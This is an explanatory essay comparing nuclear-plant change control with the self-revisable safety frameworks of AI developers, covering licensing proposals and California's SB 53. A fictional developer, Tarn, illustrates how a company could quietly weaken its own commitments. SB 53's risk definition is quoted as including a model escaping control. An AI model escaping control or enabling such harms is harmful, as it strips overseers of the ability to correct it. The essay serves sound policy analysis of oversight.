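# Whether Industrial Change Control Can Work for AI Safety Policies Without a Licensing Regulator

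## How change control works in licensed industries, and what AI safety frameworks are

The companies that build the most capable AI systems publish policies, usually called safety frameworks, on how they will test their models for catastrophic risks and what they will do if a test finds a dangerous ability. Each company writes, approves and can revise its own framework, which raises the question of whether anyone can hold the company to it.

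Other hazardous industries have faced a version of this problem for decades. Like an AI developer, the operator of a nuclear plant writes much of its own safety documentation and has good reasons to make changes, because parts wear out and engineers find better ways of working. Those industries use change control, a set of rules that determine which changes to a safety commitment an organization may make alone, which it must report, and which need permission. A license backs these rules. It is the legal permission an operator needs to carry on the activity, and the issuing body can suspend or revoke it. No regulator licenses AI developers based on their safety frameworks. Whether change control can still work for them depends on what the license contributes and what the rest of the system can do without it.

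Change control in licensed industries has five parts. The *baseline* is the fixed, recorded set of commitments to which a proposed change is compared. The *screening test* is a set of written questions the organization answers to decide whether the change needs permission. *Prior approval* is the regulator's consent, which must come before the change takes effect. *Inspection* lets the regulator examine the records and check the organization's screening decisions. A *sanction* is a penalty the regulator can impose on an organization that screened a change wrongly or went ahead without the required approval.

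All five are easy to see in the US rule on changes to nuclear plants, section 50.59 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.59).

### The rule for nuclear plants

Nobody may operate a power reactor in the United States without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). This requirement is in section 50.10 of the NRC's *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, which also contains section 50.59. An applicant submits a final safety analysis report, which describes the plant's equipment and procedures, the accidents its designers considered, and the calculations of how much radiation each accident would release.

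The operator must keep that report up to date, and it is the baseline for measuring changes. *Changes, tests, and experiments*, the current rule in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its regulations), covers the equipment described in the report, the performance that equipment must achieve, and the calculations showing that it will. The rule also covers changes made since the operator last filed an update, so nobody can measure a new change against an outdated version.

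Change control also covers changes to documents. The NRC's *Changes, Tests and Experiments* (2001), a guide for the agency's inspectors, deals with plants that no longer match their own safety reports. If an operator resolves the mismatch by rewriting the report to describe the plant as it is, the operator has changed the basis of its license, and 50.59 applies just as it would to new pipework. Purely editorial corrections to the report need no review.

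Plant staff sort proposed changes themselves, in two stages. They first decide whether a change could harm any function described in the safety report. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, wrote questions for this stage in the February 2000 draft of its *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), such as whether the change reduces redundancy, turns an automatic feature into a manual one, or adds steps to a task that operators must finish in time. The NRC commented on the drafts and then, in its *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2000), accepted the finished guidelines as a way to comply.

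In one of NEI's examples, a plant replaces bolts with different bolts of equal strength. This raises no issue, so the change drops out at this stage. In another, the plant moves its crew from 8-hour to 12-hour shifts. That change does not drop out, because the mid-shift inspection round would come every six hours instead of every four, and the safety report assumes that a broken high-energy pipe will go unnoticed for no more than four hours. The plant can recognize that this staffing decision affects safety because the assumption is part of its written baseline.

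Proposals that survive go on to the eight criteria in the rule. The operator must obtain a license amendment before acting if the change would:

1. more than minimally raise the frequency of an accident that the report covers;
2. more than minimally raise the likelihood that equipment important to safety will malfunction;
3. more than minimally worsen the consequences of such an accident;
4. more than minimally worsen the consequences of such a malfunction;
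5. create the possibility of a different type of accident;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a different result;
7. exceed or alter a design limit for one of the barriers that hold in radioactive material, such as the fuel cladding;
8. depart from a method of calculation that the report used to set the design or show that it is safe.

A change to the technical specifications, which are operating limits written into the license, also requires an amendment, whatever the answers to the eight questions.

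"More than minimal" sounds elastic, and in NEI's guidance engineering judgment often settles it. Where an operator has numbers, though, the guidance supplies cut-offs. An accident frequency may rise by up to 10 percent, and the likelihood of a malfunction may as much as double. Consequences mean radiation dose. Let *D* be the dose in the current safety analysis, *D′* the dose after the change, *L* the limit in federal regulations, and *G* the guideline in the Standard Review Plan, the handbook that NRC staff use to review safety reports. The increase is minimal if

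*D′* − *D* ≤ 0.1 × (*L* − *D*)  and  *D′* ≤ *G*.

In words, an operator may use up a tenth of its remaining margin without asking, provided that the result stays under the NRC's guideline.

### One change at two plants

Suppose an operator wants to replace the charcoal filters that clean the air leaving a plant's spent-fuel building. The new filters cost less but catch less radioactive iodine. The filters and the plants below, Ashby and Corley, are invented, but the doses come from two of NEI's worked examples.

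At Ashby, staff first check whether a more specific regulation covers the filters (none does) and whether the technical specifications mention them (we assume they don't). Next they check whether the change would harm a function described in the safety report. The report relies on the filters to limit the iodine that would escape if a crane dropped a fuel assembly. The new filters do that less well, so the proposal needs a full written evaluation.

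Most of the eight questions are easy to answer. The filters don't affect how often cranes drop things. The new type is no more likely to fail than the old, and the report already covers the result of a failure. The change creates no new kind of accident, the barriers keep their design limits, and the staff use the same method of calculation as before. Only the dose needs closer checking. In the report, a person at the edge of the site receives 50 rem (a unit of radiation dose) to the thyroid, and the new filters would raise this to 70. The limit is 300 rem and the guideline is 75. The increase of 20 rem is less than a tenth of the remaining margin, which is 0.1 × (300 − 50) = 25 rem, and the total is below the guideline, so Ashby may install the filters. It keeps the evaluation on file, updates the safety report, and describes the change in a summary that it must send to the NRC at least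 every 24 months, so the agency may not learn of the filters until they have been running for two years.

Corley wants to install the same filters. Its report gives a dose of only 25 rem, because Corley relies more on its existing filters to reduce the dose. The replacements would raise the dose to 65 rem. A tenth of Corley's margin is 27.5 rem, and the increase of 40 rem exceeds that, so Corley must apply for a license amendment and wait for it.

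Corley needs permission to reach 65 rem while Ashby can go to 70 without it, because the test measures how far a change moves a plant from what the regulator accepted. It does not measure how dangerous the plant will be afterwards, and the NRC may well approve Corley's request. NEI describes the rule as a threshold for regulatory review and leaves the final judgment of safety to other processes.

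The rules limit how far Ashby can raise the dose through a series of small steps. Its baseline is now 70 rem. A tenth of the margin would allow another 23 rem, but the guideline stops the increase at 75 rem. Above that, NEI treats an increase as minimal only if it is no more than 0.1 rem. According to the NRC, an operator has to satisfy each criterion separately, so it cannot make an accident more likely and offset that by making the accident less severe, and staff may not hide a harmful change by bundling it with an unrelated improvement.

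### Checking and punishing

The operator sorts the changes, so the reliability of the process depends largely on whether anyone checks its decisions. The operator must keep records of changes to the plant for as long as the license lasts, but the periodic summaries cover only changes evaluated against the eight criteria. Proposals that staff screened out at the earlier stage are recorded only in the plant's own files, where an inspector has to look for them. The NRC's *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (2021) instructs inspectors to learn why the agency granted the license, so that they can judge an operator's evaluation independently.

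Inspectors check only a sample of these decisions. Under the NRC's *Engineering Safety Performance Inspection* (2026), in force since July 2026, two or three inspectors visit each site every three years for up to two weeks, about 175 to 210 hours of work. These visits replaced larger team inspections that took place every four years. Inspectors may request a list of every 50.59 decision from the previous four years, including proposals that were screened out early. But the visit covers engineering in general, and only three of the procedure's five sample plans set aside time for reviewing a screening or evaluation, five hours in each case. So even in a licensed industry, the operator's own staff do most of the sorting.

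The NRC can fine an operator or order it to act, and under section 50.100 it can modify, suspend or revoke an operator's license for breaking the rules. It rarely needs to go that far. The risk of losing its license gives an operator a reason to write an honest evaluation, even if an inspector will probably never read it.

Medicines and aircraft show the same division into tiers. An American drug maker needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration before it ships a product with a major manufacturing change, must notify the agency of a moderate change when it ships or 30 days before, and lists minor changes in an annual report. An aircraft manufacturer may clear minor design changes by a method that the Federal Aviation Administration has accepted, must submit data and win approval for major ones, and must apply for a new type certificate if a change is so extensive that the whole design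 needs a fresh investigation. (American chemical plants must control changes as well, though with no comparable license behind the duty.)

### What a safety framework contains

Anthropic published the first AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish similar frameworks, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI are among those that have. The practice began voluntarily, but some law now covers it. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a framework, and the European Union's Code of Practice commits its signatories to writing one.

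The frameworks differ more in vocabulary than in design. They center on capability thresholds, which describe what a model would have to be able to do before the company treated it as dangerous. A typical threshold is the ability to give a person with modest training real help in making a biological weapon. Others concern cyberattacks or the ability to take over AI research. The company uses evaluations to test whether a model has reached a threshold or is getting close. It may ask the model questions written by experts, watch it attempt a long task, or compare what novices achieve with and without it. Required safeguards are the protections the company promises to have in place once a model reaches a threshold, such as tighter security to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or filters that block dangerous answers. Some frameworks have added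 a promise to hold back a model, or stop training it, until the safeguards are ready.

Companies approve revisions to their frameworks internally. Under the October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board of directors approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the directors. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews a proposed change and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a committee of the board oversees the result. A board can say no to a chief executive, but neither procedure requires the consent of anyone outside the company's own governance.

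### Changing the policy and changing the model

Suppose tests show that a new model exceeds the biological-weapons threshold, and the safeguards the framework requires will not be ready for six months. The developer could wait for the safeguards, or retrain the model until it no longer had the ability. Either way, the developer would be changing the model or its protections, and the framework would serve the same purpose as the safety report at Ashby. The developer could instead raise the threshold or delete the requirement for the missing safeguard. It could then release the model on the original date, as dangerous as before, and still comply fully with its policy.

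Industrial change control deals mostly with changes to the plant or the product, while the question about AI developers concerns changes to the policy. The nuclear comparison therefore needs some care. Ashby's operator could change its filters but not the standard, because the 300-rem limit is in federal regulations and the 75-rem guideline is in the NRC's handbook. An AI safety framework puts the promises and the limits into one document, which the company controls entirely.

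The nearest nuclear counterpart to a safety framework is therefore probably an operator's programs for quality assurance, security and emergency preparedness, rather than its safety report. These programs are policies about how people will behave, and NEI lists them as having their own change rules, in section 50.54. Roughly, an operator needs the NRC's approval only for revisions that weaken a program. A similar rule could apply to a safety framework with little adaptation, if there were somebody to approve such revisions.

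Regulators change their standards too, and the NRC is trying to loosen this one. When the agency last overhauled 50.59, in 1999, operators were already complaining that they had to file amendment requests for changes that hardly affected the plant, and NEI reported that some had dropped beneficial changes to avoid the paperwork. In July 2026 the NRC proposed a rewrite of its reactor rules that would go further. As Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) explains, operators could use numerical risk estimates to show that an increase is minimal. They could also change some methods of calculation that now need the agency's review, if they adopt an acceptable program for validating those methods. The second proposal would weaken the eighth criterion, which stops operators from improving their results by changing how they are calculated.

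The public had until August 31 to comment. The proposal appears to have still been pending in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) described a different, narrower rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalized under the executive order behind the effort. Whatever the proposal's merits, the NRC had to publish the text, give reasons and take objections before anything changed, and the operators who stand to gain cannot adopt it themselves.

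Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such comparisons point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz answers that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not closely alike, because it supplies concepts and because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is also informative.

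For change control, the comparison between licensed industries and AI safety frameworks is weakest in measurement. The filters at Ashby and Corley were easy to classify because both plants had a dose on record and an agreed way to recalculate it. Nobody has a comparable unit for how much a reworded threshold adds to the chance of a catastrophe. A test for "more than a minimal increase" in that chance would depend on judgment, and who made the judgment would matter a good deal. Some revisions can be assessed without such a unit. A reader comparing both versions can see that deleting a required safeguard, or replacing "we will" with "we may", weakens a commitment.

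The table applies the five parts to a nuclear plant and to an AI developer that has only its own policy. It leaves out SB 53, the EU Code and any outside reviewers.

| Part | Nuclear plant under 10 CFR 50.59 | AI developer under its own policy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The safety analysis report, on file with the NRC and kept up to date | The framework's current text, which the company can replace |
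| Screening test | Eight criteria in federal regulations, with industry guidance that the NRC accepted | Whatever questions the company chooses to put to itself |
| Prior approval | A license amendment from the NRC for any change that meets a criterion | The company's own board or executives |
| Inspection | NRC inspectors, who can demand the records and visit the plant | None, except by the company's invitation |
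| Sanction | Fines, orders, and suspension or revocation of the license | Criticism, and perhaps the loss of staff or customers |

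## The case that change control fails without a license

On one view, an AI developer that has only its own safety framework does not have a weak form of change control. It has none, and better drafting would not help. The argument has five premises:

1. A screening test compares a proposed change with a baseline.
2. A baseline that its owner can edit constrains nothing, because the owner can edit first and act afterwards.
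3. Only someone with power over the activity can refuse a change.
4. Without inspection, nobody outside the organization knows whether its practice matches its text.
5. An organization can treat a fine as a cost, but it cannot treat the loss of its permission to operate that way.

On this view, somebody outside the company has to control the safety policy's text and be able to stop the activity, which in practice means a licensing agency.

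The nuclear plant at Corley shows how much the argument depends on the second premise. Corley needed permission for its new filters because its safety report gave a dose of 25 rem and the filters would raise it to 65. Suppose Corley had been free to write 50 rem into the report first. The increase would then have been 15 rem, under the 25 rem that a plant at that level may add without permission, and Corley could have installed the same filters immediately. Corley can't do this because the NRC treats rewriting the report as a change in its own right.

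### A developer at its own threshold

Imagine a developer called Tarn, which is testing how much a new model helps novices plan a biological attack. Tarn's framework has a threshold of 20 points. If the model raises the novices' scores by that much over what they manage with a search engine, Tarn must hold it back until the company has secured the weights against professional thieves. The model scores 26. The security work will take until spring, and a rival is launching next month. (Tarn and its figures are fictional.)

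Tarn's executives could raise the threshold to 30 on Monday and release the model on Thursday, and the release would comply with the framework. They might have a defensible reason for the new number, such as evidence that the test overestimates the danger, but the people judging that reason would have a stake in the release because they need it.

Someone inside Tarn might object, and the board might side with her. That would be some check, but the board could reverse its decision the next month, and it answers to investors who are waiting for the launch. Outsiders can object but have no power to refuse approval.

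Tarn could also change the test without changing its published framework. If the novices get two hours with the model instead of two days, their gain might fall from 26 points to 17. The model would then pass, because the threshold is still 20, and to outsiders it would look safer. The nuclear rule covers this kind of change in its criterion on departing from a method of calculation, but that criterion works only because an inspector can ask to see the calculations.

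Then there is the money. Let *G* be what Tarn gains by releasing early, *F* the fine for breaking its framework, and *p* the chance that an authority finds out and proves it. A company that cared only about money would go ahead whenever

*p* × *F* < *G*.

If Tarn would gain $400 million by launching early and faces a one-in-five chance of a $50 million fine, the expected fine is $10 million, so launching early is profitable. At those odds, the fine would have to exceed $2 billion to make it unprofitable. Losing permission to operate would cost Tarn all its future profits, which for a leading developer are probably worth far more than one early launch.

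### What has to be fixed, and who has to fix it

The argument conflates two claims that need different support. The first is the logical claim that nobody can screen a change without a baseline that stays fixed during the screening. The second is the institutional claim that a licensing agency must be what keeps that baseline fixed.

The first two premises support the logical claim and are hard to dispute, though "constrains nothing" goes too far. An edit takes time, may embarrass the company, and leaves copies of the old version in other people's hands. Tarn's executives would be less comfortable revising the policy on Monday if a journalist could compare the two versions on Tuesday. The second premise establishes only that nobody can judge an edit against the edited text. They need the earlier text and some way to hold the company to it.

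A license is one such means, but a statute, a contract with a large customer, or a standard written by the government could also fix the text. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, calls for a government standard. Federal agencies would define a scale of hazard levels and the safeguards each level requires, much as the Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities into hazard categories. Federal examiners would work inside the companies, with full access to facilities and models, and check that the safeguards match the risk. Tarn could not edit that scale or quietly shorten its test. The proposal would therefore meet the first, second and fourth premises without requiring a license.

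The institutional claim therefore rests on the third and fifth premises. The third is the stronger, because some releases cannot be undone. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of LLaMa, a language model that Meta announced in February 2023. Researchers could apply for access to its weights, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. No penalty would have reversed this, so for harms of this kind the power to refuse a release in advance is more useful than any power to punish it afterward.

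But an agency can have the power to block an activity without licensing it. Anderljung and colleagues point out that authorities sometimes deny market access for activities that need no authorization. For example, the Securities and Exchange Commission can bar people from serving as directors of public companies. A legislature could let an agency stop a particular AI release without requiring approval for every release.

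Under a license, Tarn cannot proceed until the agency agrees, whereas under a power to stop releases, Tarn can proceed unless the agency notices in time to intervene, and Tarn knows far more about its model than the agency does. This is probably the best reason to prefer a license, and it is a better one than the fifth premise.

The fifth premise describes a difference of degree. Anderljung and colleagues themselves think the threat of large fines may be a strong incentive to comply, and a fine set as a share of revenue could exceed $2 billion for the biggest developers. The threat of revocation works only if the company believes it. A developer whose models run in hospitals and banks would know that an agency might hesitate to shut it down.

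*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) offers a technical answer to this problem. Manufacturers could build AI chips that need a cryptographic license before they will carry out a very large training run. The license would expire, so an authority could revoke it by declining to renew it. The agency would no longer have to bring itself to switch anything off to stop new training runs, but an expired license would not affect models that Tarn had already trained.

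### What advocates of licensing have proposed

The main advocates of licensing argue that it would prevent harm better than the alternatives, which is a weaker claim than the five premises. They do not argue that change control fails without licensing. They write mostly about models and say little about companies rewriting their own policies.

The standard early statement of the case for licensing is a paper by Anderljung and colleagues, whose 24 authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They expect that self-regulation alone "will likely be insufficient" for the most capable models. They observe that an ordinary supervisory authority penalizes companies after the fact, while a license is preventive. A developer would need a license to deploy a model widely and would keep it by showing that it met safety standards. They also consider requiring a license for development,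 because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use models internally, and they compare this to the special certificates that experimental aircraft need for test flights. But they present licensing as one option among several, warranted only for the highest-risk activities, and warn that it could be excessive for the AI systems of 2023.

Salvador (2024), in *Certified Safe*, describes a scheme in much more detail, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs. Under what he calls approval regulation, a company cannot legally sell a product, or sometimes even develop it, until a regulator has approved it based on experiments. The developer would first need authorization to train any model above a large threshold of computing power. During training, the regulator and the developer would together write a "certification basis", in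 which the regulator lists the requirements for release and the developer plans an experiment to meet each one. The developer would then run the experiments, and the regulator would check the results and set conditions for use. The regulator could order a recall if new dangers appeared.

The certification basis is the baseline that Tarn lacks. Tarn would help write it, but could not change 20 to 30 after seeing the score, or cut the novices' time without the regulator's knowledge.

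Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell were more cautious about the comparison with medicines in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They concluded that approval regulation would fit frontier AI poorly if governments applied it simplistically, partly because the product is hard to define and its harms are hard to estimate.

Later work deals more with how to introduce licensing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a gradual route in which companies first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and may eventually need approval in advance. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) ask whether American courts would allow a scheme like aviation, drug and nuclear licensing. They think approval regulation would probably survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment, but Congress would have to pass a new law to authorize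 it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already supported licensing requirements in testimony to the US Senate in 2023, as Salvador records. Company heads returned to the idea in 2026. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for the US government to be able to block dangerous models as it stops unsafe airplanes from taking off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants governments to have the power to block ‘dangerous’* (2026). Anthropic's accompanying *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes government authority to "block or deter" dangerous deployments.

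Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, followed in July with a proposal modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), an industry-funded body that oversees American brokers under SEC supervision. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that developers at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States, which amounts to prior approval.

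It is less clear how far OpenAI would now go. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) listed Altman, Amodei and Hassabis as supporters of bodies that could limit access to systems they judged too dangerous. A month earlier, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) had drawn a sharp contrast between the companies because the evaluator in OpenAI's own proposal could not block a deployment. Such an evaluator would provide inspection but would not meet the third premise. Outside the companies, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called in October for an approval process like that of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to Shibu's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process* (2026).

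Most of these schemes would license the release of a model. If a regulator applied its own threshold to Tarn's model, Tarn would gain nothing by raising the number in its framework to 30 or 300. The edit would be harmless, so nobody would need to control it. But any promise in the framework that the regulator's tests did not cover would be as easy to drop as before. Anderljung and colleagues mention in a footnote that governments could license either the activity or the entity. If an agency licensed the company and made the framework a condition of the license, Tarn would need consent to weaken the framework, much as a nuclear operator does for its emergency plan. The five premises describe this second design, which has had much less attention.

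### Objections and replies

To approve a model or a revision, a regulator would need requirements to check it against. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy write that there is "no settled science of frontier assessment". Benchmarks stop being informative once models score near the top, results carry uncertainty that nobody reports, and a certificate issued on one date is weak evidence about a system that changes afterwards. Supporters of licensing largely agree. Salvador lists specifying the requirements among five major challenges for his scheme, and Anthropic (2026) describes the discipline of evaluating and governing frontier AI as young.

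Supporters can answer that agencies have often started with crude criteria. According to Salvador, the FDA gained the power to demand evidence of safety in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed more than 100 people, but at first it had only 60 days to reject a drug. In 1962, Congress required trials of effectiveness and allowed a longer review. Regulating framework revisions would also be easier than regulating models, because a regulator could see that 30 is a weaker threshold than 20 without deciding how safe Tarn's model is.

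This reply works when an edit plainly weakens the policy. It doesn't help much if Tarn replaces its test with a different one and claims the new one is better, because the regulator would have to know something about tests to judge that claim. The objection is therefore serious for licensing models and considerably less serious for controlling edits.

It is fair to ask why the people who run the biggest labs now want regulation. A license that a large company could get with some legal work might keep a start-up out of the market. Anderljung and colleagues concede that regulation can strengthen incumbents even when the regulators are expert, and suggest subsidies for smaller organizations. The usual reply is to exempt smaller developers. Hassabis would exempt start-ups and academics whose models fall below the frontier, and Salvador would cover only models that take an enormous amount of computing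 power to train. By his figures, the most capable models already cost over $100 million each in 2024, so a company that reached that threshold would hardly be small.

An exemption spares small companies the paperwork, but it helps less when a company is about to catch up with the leaders, because that is when it would first need a license. Under Hassabis's plan, the established labs would also help design the early tests. A license that controlled only whether companies could weaken their promises would probably favor incumbents less, since a newcomer could comply by keeping its promises.

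Speed is a more practical worry. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. An FDA review team has 6 to 10 months to decide on a drug, which would be a long time at the pace AI develops. Mark and Scher think administrative procedure may be too burdensome for AI, and they call the constraints on agency rulemaking the largest obstacle to approval regulation.

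An agency that is slow at rulemaking, which means writing standards, can still decide individual applications quickly. Hassabis's plan aims to do both quickly, with reviews of up to 30 days and tests that change perhaps every quarter. Lorica, who describes himself as cautious about new regulation, still calls short delays to complete safety testing "a reasonable compromise" in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (2026).

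Delaying a framework revision is also easier than delaying a model. Companies could strengthen a promise without consent, so Tarn would be working under the stricter of the two versions while it waited. The wait would delay the launch. It would also harm safety if companies kept outdated tests because replacing them required an application. Nuclear operators have dropped beneficial changes for that reason.

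Agencies can also be captured, meaning they come to serve the industries they oversee. Anderljung and colleagues attribute this danger to a gap in expertise, because a regulator that understands less than the company ends up relying on what the company tells it. Lorica expects agencies to struggle to hire enough people who understand frontier models. Industry funding can also lead to capture. Hassabis expects most of the funding for his standards body to come from industry, and both Lorica and the Council on Foreign Relations article cite the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the banks whose securities they rated and gave top grades to bad mortgage debt before the 2008 crisis.

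There are partial remedies. Anderljung and colleagues suggest waiting periods before regulators can take industry jobs, staff rotation, and independent experts. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would stop AI companies from funding any of the process that defines "safe" and "tested", and let them pay for shared testing equipment instead. Fortune (2026) relayed a report that the SEC would oversee a new standards body, which would at least put that body under a government agency.

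Defenders of licensing can add that even a compromised regulator might do better than Tarn's own board, which is captured by definition. But it might not always do better, because a captured agency's approval can reassure the public and other governments when it shouldn't. They are less likely to mistake a company's assessment of itself for an inspection.

Finally, licensed industries have also had disasters. Salvador, writing in 2024, praises the FAA's record, counting only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. A midair collision over Washington then killed 67 people in January 2025. The FAA also certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice abroad, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had made one of the aircraft's automatic flight controls more powerful during development, and some of the FAA engineers responsible for certification did not know.

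A fair but incomplete reply is that such failures show only that a license is not enough, while the argument requires only that it be necessary. The FAA had the power to ground the 737 MAX and used it in 2019. But it had lacked knowledge of a change, which is the subject of the fourth premise, and the license did not make up for that. An AI regulator would make the same mistake if it approved Tarn's model because of a score of 17 without learning that the novices had been given two hours instead of two days.

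## The case that publication laws are enough: California and New York

California and New York require an AI developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. Neither state licenses developers, and a developer may rewrite its framework without approval. Supporters call this "trust but verify". They think a state will learn more by enforcing companies' own commitments than by writing detailed rules for a technology it doesn't yet understand.

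California developed this approach after a veto in 2024, when its governor, Gavin Newsom, rejected SB 1047, an earlier and stricter AI safety bill. In his veto message, which a California Assembly committee quoted in its analysis of SB 53, he agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected to a solution that was not based on an empirical study of where AI was heading. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who set out the "trust but verify" idea in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). He signed SB 53 in September 2025.

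Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explain the reasoning behind the law. Governments face what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. California's answer is to collect evidence while it waits. The companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check what the companies claim. (Several contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the law. One writer is now at the state office that receives its reports, another is at Anthropic, and an adviser is at OpenAI.)

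The argument also has support on the free-market right. John Bailey, writing for the American Enterprise Institute in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

Singer and colleagues argue that publication is enough for now, because it makes companies keep their promises and gives later lawmakers something to work from. They also write that SB 53 should not be the last word on governing advanced AI.

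### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (chapter 138, Statutes of 2025) classifies developers by computing power and revenue. It defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

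A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents the model contributes to by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control.

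The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects. Four form the core of any framework: thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the review of both before the developer releases a model or uses it extensively in-house, and the use of outside assessors. Five more are recognized standards, security for unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance and the risks of internal use. The tenth is how the developer updates the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update.

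The developer must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate", so a review may end with no change. If the developer makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. The report summarizes the risk assessments carried out under the framework, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps the framework required. The developer may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the kind of information removed and why, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

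Other information goes only to the state. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

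Two provisions are meant to keep this information accurate. The first bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and bars large ones from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. Good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt. The second protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. They may go to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and share the reports with directors every quarter.

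A large developer that breaks its framework, makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or fails to publish a required document faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect it. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish transparency reports and report incidents.

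### Tarn under SB 53

Assume that Tarn, the fictional developer whose model scored 26 against a threshold of 20, earns enough to count as a large frontier developer. Under a purely voluntary framework, Tarn could have ignored its own policy and released the model, but under SB 53 that would be a violation even if nobody were harmed. The law therefore also gives Tarn's executives a new reason to change the policy before they release the model.

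Suppose they raise the threshold to 30 on Monday and release the model on Thursday. The transparency report is due by Thursday and must summarize the test and its result. The new framework and its justification are not due until 30 days after the edit. For almost four weeks, the public might see a reported score of 26 next to a published limit of 20.

The statute does not settle which version binds Tarn in the meantime. A lawyer could argue that Tarn must comply with the framework it publishes, so an unpublished edit has no effect. But Tarn could avoid that dispute by publishing the new text on Monday.

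SB 53 supplies a baseline because a public official can now enforce the published text. But the developer can still replace that text, and as the Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out, the law doesn't specify the standards or methods that a framework must contain. Tarn must describe its thresholds, but it could set them at 20, 30 or 300 points, or describe them without using a number. The Attorney General could perhaps argue that an empty framework fails to comply, but a vague one would be harder to challenge.

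The act penalizes broken promises, which gives developers an incentive to lower their legal risk by making fewer precise ones. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

The screening test is weaker than the baseline. A nuclear operator works through eight criteria, but Tarn only has to decide whether a change is "material", which the statute doesn't define. Raising the limit from 20 to 30 is surely material. It is less obvious that cutting the novices' time with the model from two days to two hours, in an appendix on methods, is material. Tarn makes that judgment, and if it decides an edit is immaterial, it doesn't have to publish or justify it.

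Even for a material change, the act requires a justification but does not require developers to list what changed, mark the differences or keep old versions online. A company could explain its new threshold without mentioning the shorter test. That would be a silent revision, meaning a material change that the developer's own account does not identify. To find it, someone would have to compare the new version with a saved copy of the previous one.

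A developer could fill part of the gap, because its framework has to describe how it makes updates. If Tarn's framework promised that the board would consult an outside panel before weakening any threshold, skipping the panel would probably break the law. This is the closest SB 53 comes to the change control that nuclear operators use. But Tarn could abolish the panel whenever it wanted, as long as it consulted the panel first.

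SB 53 does not require prior approval, so nobody outside the company can refuse a change. The public may learn of it only after the model is released.

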